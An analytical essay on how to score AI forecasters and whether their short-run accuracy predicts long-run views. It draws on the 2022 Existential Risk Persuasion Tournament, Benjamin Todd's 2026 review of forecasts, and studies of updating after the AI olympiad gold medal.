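Each question moves the score by 0.58 bits one way or the other. The average gain is 0.117 bits, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.573. Over *n* questions the expected lead grows in proportion to *n*, but the standard deviation grows only with √*n*. The lead reaches twice the standard deviation, a common threshold for ruling out luck, at

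*n* = (2 × 0.573 / 0.117)² ≈ 96 questions.

If the forecasters give 80% and 20% instead, about 7 questions are enough. A few questions on which people differ sharply are therefore more useful than many on which they nearly agree.

These figures assume independence, which AI questions lack. If the average correlation between results is ρ, then *n* questions carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

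independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, the 96 questions are worth fewer than 5, and no number of extra questions of the same kind can raise the total above 1/ρ = 5. Questions about other subjects help more, because a better training method for language models doesn't affect the price of hydrogen.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

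By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to do. The last column, calculated from those probabilities, shows how strongly each result favours the experts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Evidence for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
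| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

If the four results were independent, they would add up to 6 bits of evidence, or 65 to 1 for the experts. If they all depended on the same underlying progress, so that an olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold, and the evidence would be 1.9 bits, or less than 4 to 1. The actual strength of the evidence is presumably between the two.

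There are two more reasons for caution. The olympiad question asked for a year, so it could be scored in 2025 only because AI had won. If AI had failed, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would not yet have received any credit for their doubts. The tournament also had few AI experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI timelines with the institute, reports that five of them answered one of the questions about AGI and nine answered another.

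Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. The experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts in both fields expected more progress in their own technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Someone who scored only the AI questions would have concluded that experts forecast better in general.

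Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so these rules did well. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

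The institute had hoped to learn whose views on extinction to trust. It compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their forecasts of several long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as likely to be worried as inaccurate ones.

Part of the reason may be that the short-run questions did not divide people much. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports significantly more agreement about near-term AI than about its risks. A rough measure of accuracy would also make a modest relationship harder to detect. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill and the rest is luck, a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, about the smallest that a study of 169 people can distinguish from zero. So the result rules out only a strong link between accuracy and views on risk.

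### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with progress since early 2025. He began with his March 2025 article and five forecasts he had made for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he joined that August. He then added other people's forecasts on similar subjects.

| Who | Forecast | What happened |
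|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes 3-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| The authors of *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
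| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months mostly took six to 18 months. Overall, progress ran at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which made that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts, even though its revenue figure was too low.

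Three of Todd's own five panel forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had also given only a 7% chance to AI solving a problem like the one in the second row by December 2027. He attributes his errors to assuming a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and to misreading how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% suggests a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

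Todd chose most of his comparisons after the results were in, so his ranking of the groups is less certain than the direction of the error. The groups also answered different questions. The researchers' median date for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem was 2054, while the median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance of AI solving, *or substantially helping to solve*, one by 2040. The easier wording explains some of the gap between those two groups of experts.

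### Which predictions get counted

A different selection of predictions can reverse Todd's verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve predictions, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. The four that failed included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. People notice extreme predictions, so a list of the loudest ones will contain many that were too bold. The ledger also marks each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never does.

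The results for other lists fall in between. Alexander judged that, overall, the researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey had got the pace of 32 milestones "just right". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median survey forecast was close on most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd, who forecast the same benchmark on a different panel, expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

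The form of the questions also affects which forecasters look right. Benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can mark, and Naam argues that this leaves out messy work. Forecasters who expected AI to do well at everything will therefore look better when judged on benchmarks than on ordinary office jobs.

Publishing the whole list of questions before anyone knows the answers, as the institute did with its 172, solves much of this because nobody can later drop the questions that prove embarrassing. Somebody still has to choose the questions, so readers should check whether both sides would have accepted the list at the time.

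### Both wrong in the same direction

Experts gave the actual olympiad result, a gold medal, almost four times the probability that superforecasters did, but still less than one chance in eleven. On a logarithmic score, the superforecasters lost 5.4 bits and the experts lost 3.5, so the 1.9-bit difference between the groups was smaller than either group's loss.

An onlooker who considers only these two views will conclude that the experts were right. Suppose instead that the onlooker had given each group's view a 45% probability and kept 10% for a third view, that AI was moving much faster than either group thought. If gold had a 60% chance under that third view, then after the medal the superforecasters' view falls to 9.5%, the experts' falls to 35.5%, and the third, which hardly anybody held, rises to 55%. Two people settling a bet can easily miss this, because the bet only determines which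 of them was less wrong.

Both sides of a disagreement can also turn out to be right. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and there was none. In November the writer Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepted that people who predicted fast technical progress had been right, but asked where the growth and the job losses were. That is a fair challenge to anyone who predicted an upheaval by now, but it is not evidence against Todd, who expected no large effect by this date.

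Sometimes we can see the shared error before we know the result. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain various outcomes in 2027. On one question about a programming contest, optimists and pessimists alike were too sure, giving ranges so narrow and scattered that no outcome could fall inside more than half of them.

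### Whether people move

Participants in the four-month tournament earned money for arguments that persuaded others. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved the other much. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. It makes more sense if people look for support for what they already think when results are unlikely to embarrass them. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

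Participants commenting on Astral Codex Ten gave more ordinary explanations for why views barely changed. One said that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion. A biology expert could not properly make the case that engineered diseases were a serious risk, partly because the rules restricted dangerous information. Others blamed the number of questions and the slow exchange of written comments. One commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. These are good reasons to doubt that the tournament was a fair test of persuasion, but the later adversarial collaboration removed several of the problems, and its participants barely changed their views either.

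Results might persuade people where arguments don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, and it solved one in September.

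A forecaster who updates properly shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. If they expect to be more worried next year, they should be more worried now. People who shorten their timelines year after year are therefore probably moving too little each time, even if every step looks large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi made this complaint in November 2026, when many people revised their timelines after a report from METR. He agreed with the direction but thought they should have made many of the changes months earlier.

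Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved closer together since 2023, and nearly all the movement seems to have been Erdil's. In 2023 Erdil's median for AI being able to do 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, around 2063, and Kokotajlo's was 4 years away. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Kokotajlo still expects superintelligence in 2027. Their odds have converged too. In 2023 Kokotajlo gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance and Erdil gave it 6%, a gap of about four bits in log odds. Kokotajlo now gives AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 a chance of over 50% and Erdil gives it about 20%, a gap of at least two bits. The comparison is rough because the events are not the same.

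Christiano has changed his mind more than he said he would. In 2022 he expected an AI olympiad gold to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 to perhaps 40%. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, if nobody slows down. Losing the bet can explain only a small part of that change. He has seen sixteen more months of progress since the medal, and nobody can say what he would think now if AI had scored 34 and missed gold.

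### Reasons for not moving

People who keep their view after their prediction fails often say that it didn't test the main point of disagreement. They may be right, but anyone can say this afterwards, so it helps to know whether they said it before the result was known.

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* explains why a bettor called Kelvin expected, in 2023, that AI would win olympiad gold. He thought that once machines beat people at mathematics, there would be no fundamental ability left in which people were better. He worried that others had no settled view and so wouldn't be surprised by any result, and he wanted them to commit to a view in advance. He also wrote that if AI didn't come close, he would conclude that superintelligence was further away and that the main obstacle was finding good ways to search for solutions, not a lack of computing power.

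Two years before the medal, several commenters replied that they wouldn't learn much from it. One expected AI to solve mathematics soon because programs can check proofs, which lets a machine practise on its own. Another expected systems that were excellent at mathematics but useless at most real tasks. These commenters can give the medal little weight without changing their standards, unlike someone who called olympiad mathematics a test of true reasoning before July 2025 and only pattern-matching afterwards.

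Consistency also limits what a person can say in advance, as it did for Christiano, because the rises and falls they plan must balance once weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a sceptic gives transformative AI by 2035 a 20% chance and gives some milestone a 30% chance of being reached next year. If the sceptic would drop to 17% after a failure, then success must raise the figure to

(0.20 − 0.7 × 0.17) / 0.3 = 27%.

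Someone who says that a success wouldn't change their view must also say that a failure wouldn't. Few people seem willing to say both, and asking them to put a number on how much each result would change their view quickly shows whether they think the test is relevant to it.

Another common reply is that the result was old news, as Epoch AI argued about the olympiad. This excuses people from updating in July 2025 only if they had already updated, and a dated record of their forecasts would show whether they had. Losers may also say they were careless. Christiano conceded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that little careful thought had gone into the bet, but he wrote that in 2022, before the outcome was known, so he would have had to apply the same excuse to a win.

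Mixed cases are harder to judge. Barnett deserves credit for saying when he made his bet that benchmarks might run far ahead of economic effects, but declining to name a better test after he lost counts against him. Hanania openly concedes the technical predictions and now disagrees about growth instead, which is reasonable so long as he says how much growth, by when, would change his mind.

### From the next few years to the next century

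Most of the short-run evidence covers no more than a few years, while the dispute about extinction covers a century or more. Sempere (2023) points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that nobody can practise on distant questions, since each takes decades to resolve. Practising on short-run questions may also teach bad habits. For example, assuming that things will change more slowly than you think works well for next year but may be a terrible rule for 2060. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, doubted that anyone could forecast usefully more than a few years ahead. Karger and colleagues also accept that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict unprecedented events.

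Skill may also fail to carry over from one subject to another. Alexander reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, yet they too underestimate AI. A strong general record therefore hasn't ensured accurate forecasts about AI, even over a few months. Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote years in advance. Its technical predictions held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not, since extending an exponential trend works for computing power but not for elections.

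Long-run forecasts can change greatly with how the question is asked and which experts answer. The institute found that members of the public gave chances of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower when it asked for odds instead of percentages. One of its employees thought the tournament's participants were less affected, but nobody had tested that. Hadshar reports that five AI experts gave a median chance of 25% that world output would grow by over 15% in some year before 2100. When the institute asked again after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave 5%.

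The usual reply is that no better public test exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends scoring forecasters on intermediate questions, because a US government tournament from 2011 to 2015 showed that such scores can identify people who forecast much better than average. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to extend the method to questions about the distant future. The alternatives are to trust credentials, eloquence or one's own judgement, which have even less of a track record.

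The tournament's one other measure was how well people predicted the other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower risks of extinction. But most participants underestimated AI progress, so it is doubtful that skill at predicting their forecasts indicates skill at predicting AI.

The objection and the reply are compatible. An onlooker can use the short-run record and discount it. Say that the record makes it 80% likely that Ana understands AI's next few years better than Ben does, and that there is a 30% chance that whoever is better at the near future is also better at the distant one. Otherwise the record is irrelevant. The onlooker should then trust Ana's distant forecasts over Ben's with probability

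0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%.

Even a perfect record would raise this only to 65%. More short-run questions can't get past that limit, but evidence that accuracy lasts could.

How much to discount a short-run result depends on the claim it is being applied to. A forecaster who thought in 2022 that an olympiad gold was decades away also has to move the later steps in their timeline to earlier dates, so short-run results bear quite directly on when AI will automate research. They bear much less on whether people would lose control of it or how governments would respond. Bad records are also more informative than good ones, because a person who badly misjudged the last three years probably misunderstands the pace of AI, while a person who got them right may just have extrapolated a trend that will change.

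The first direct check on whether accuracy lasts will come in 2030, when the tournament's next group of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 3.2 bits, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only 0.1 bits. However, only five AI experts answered, and the result depends on what Bostrom is willing to say.
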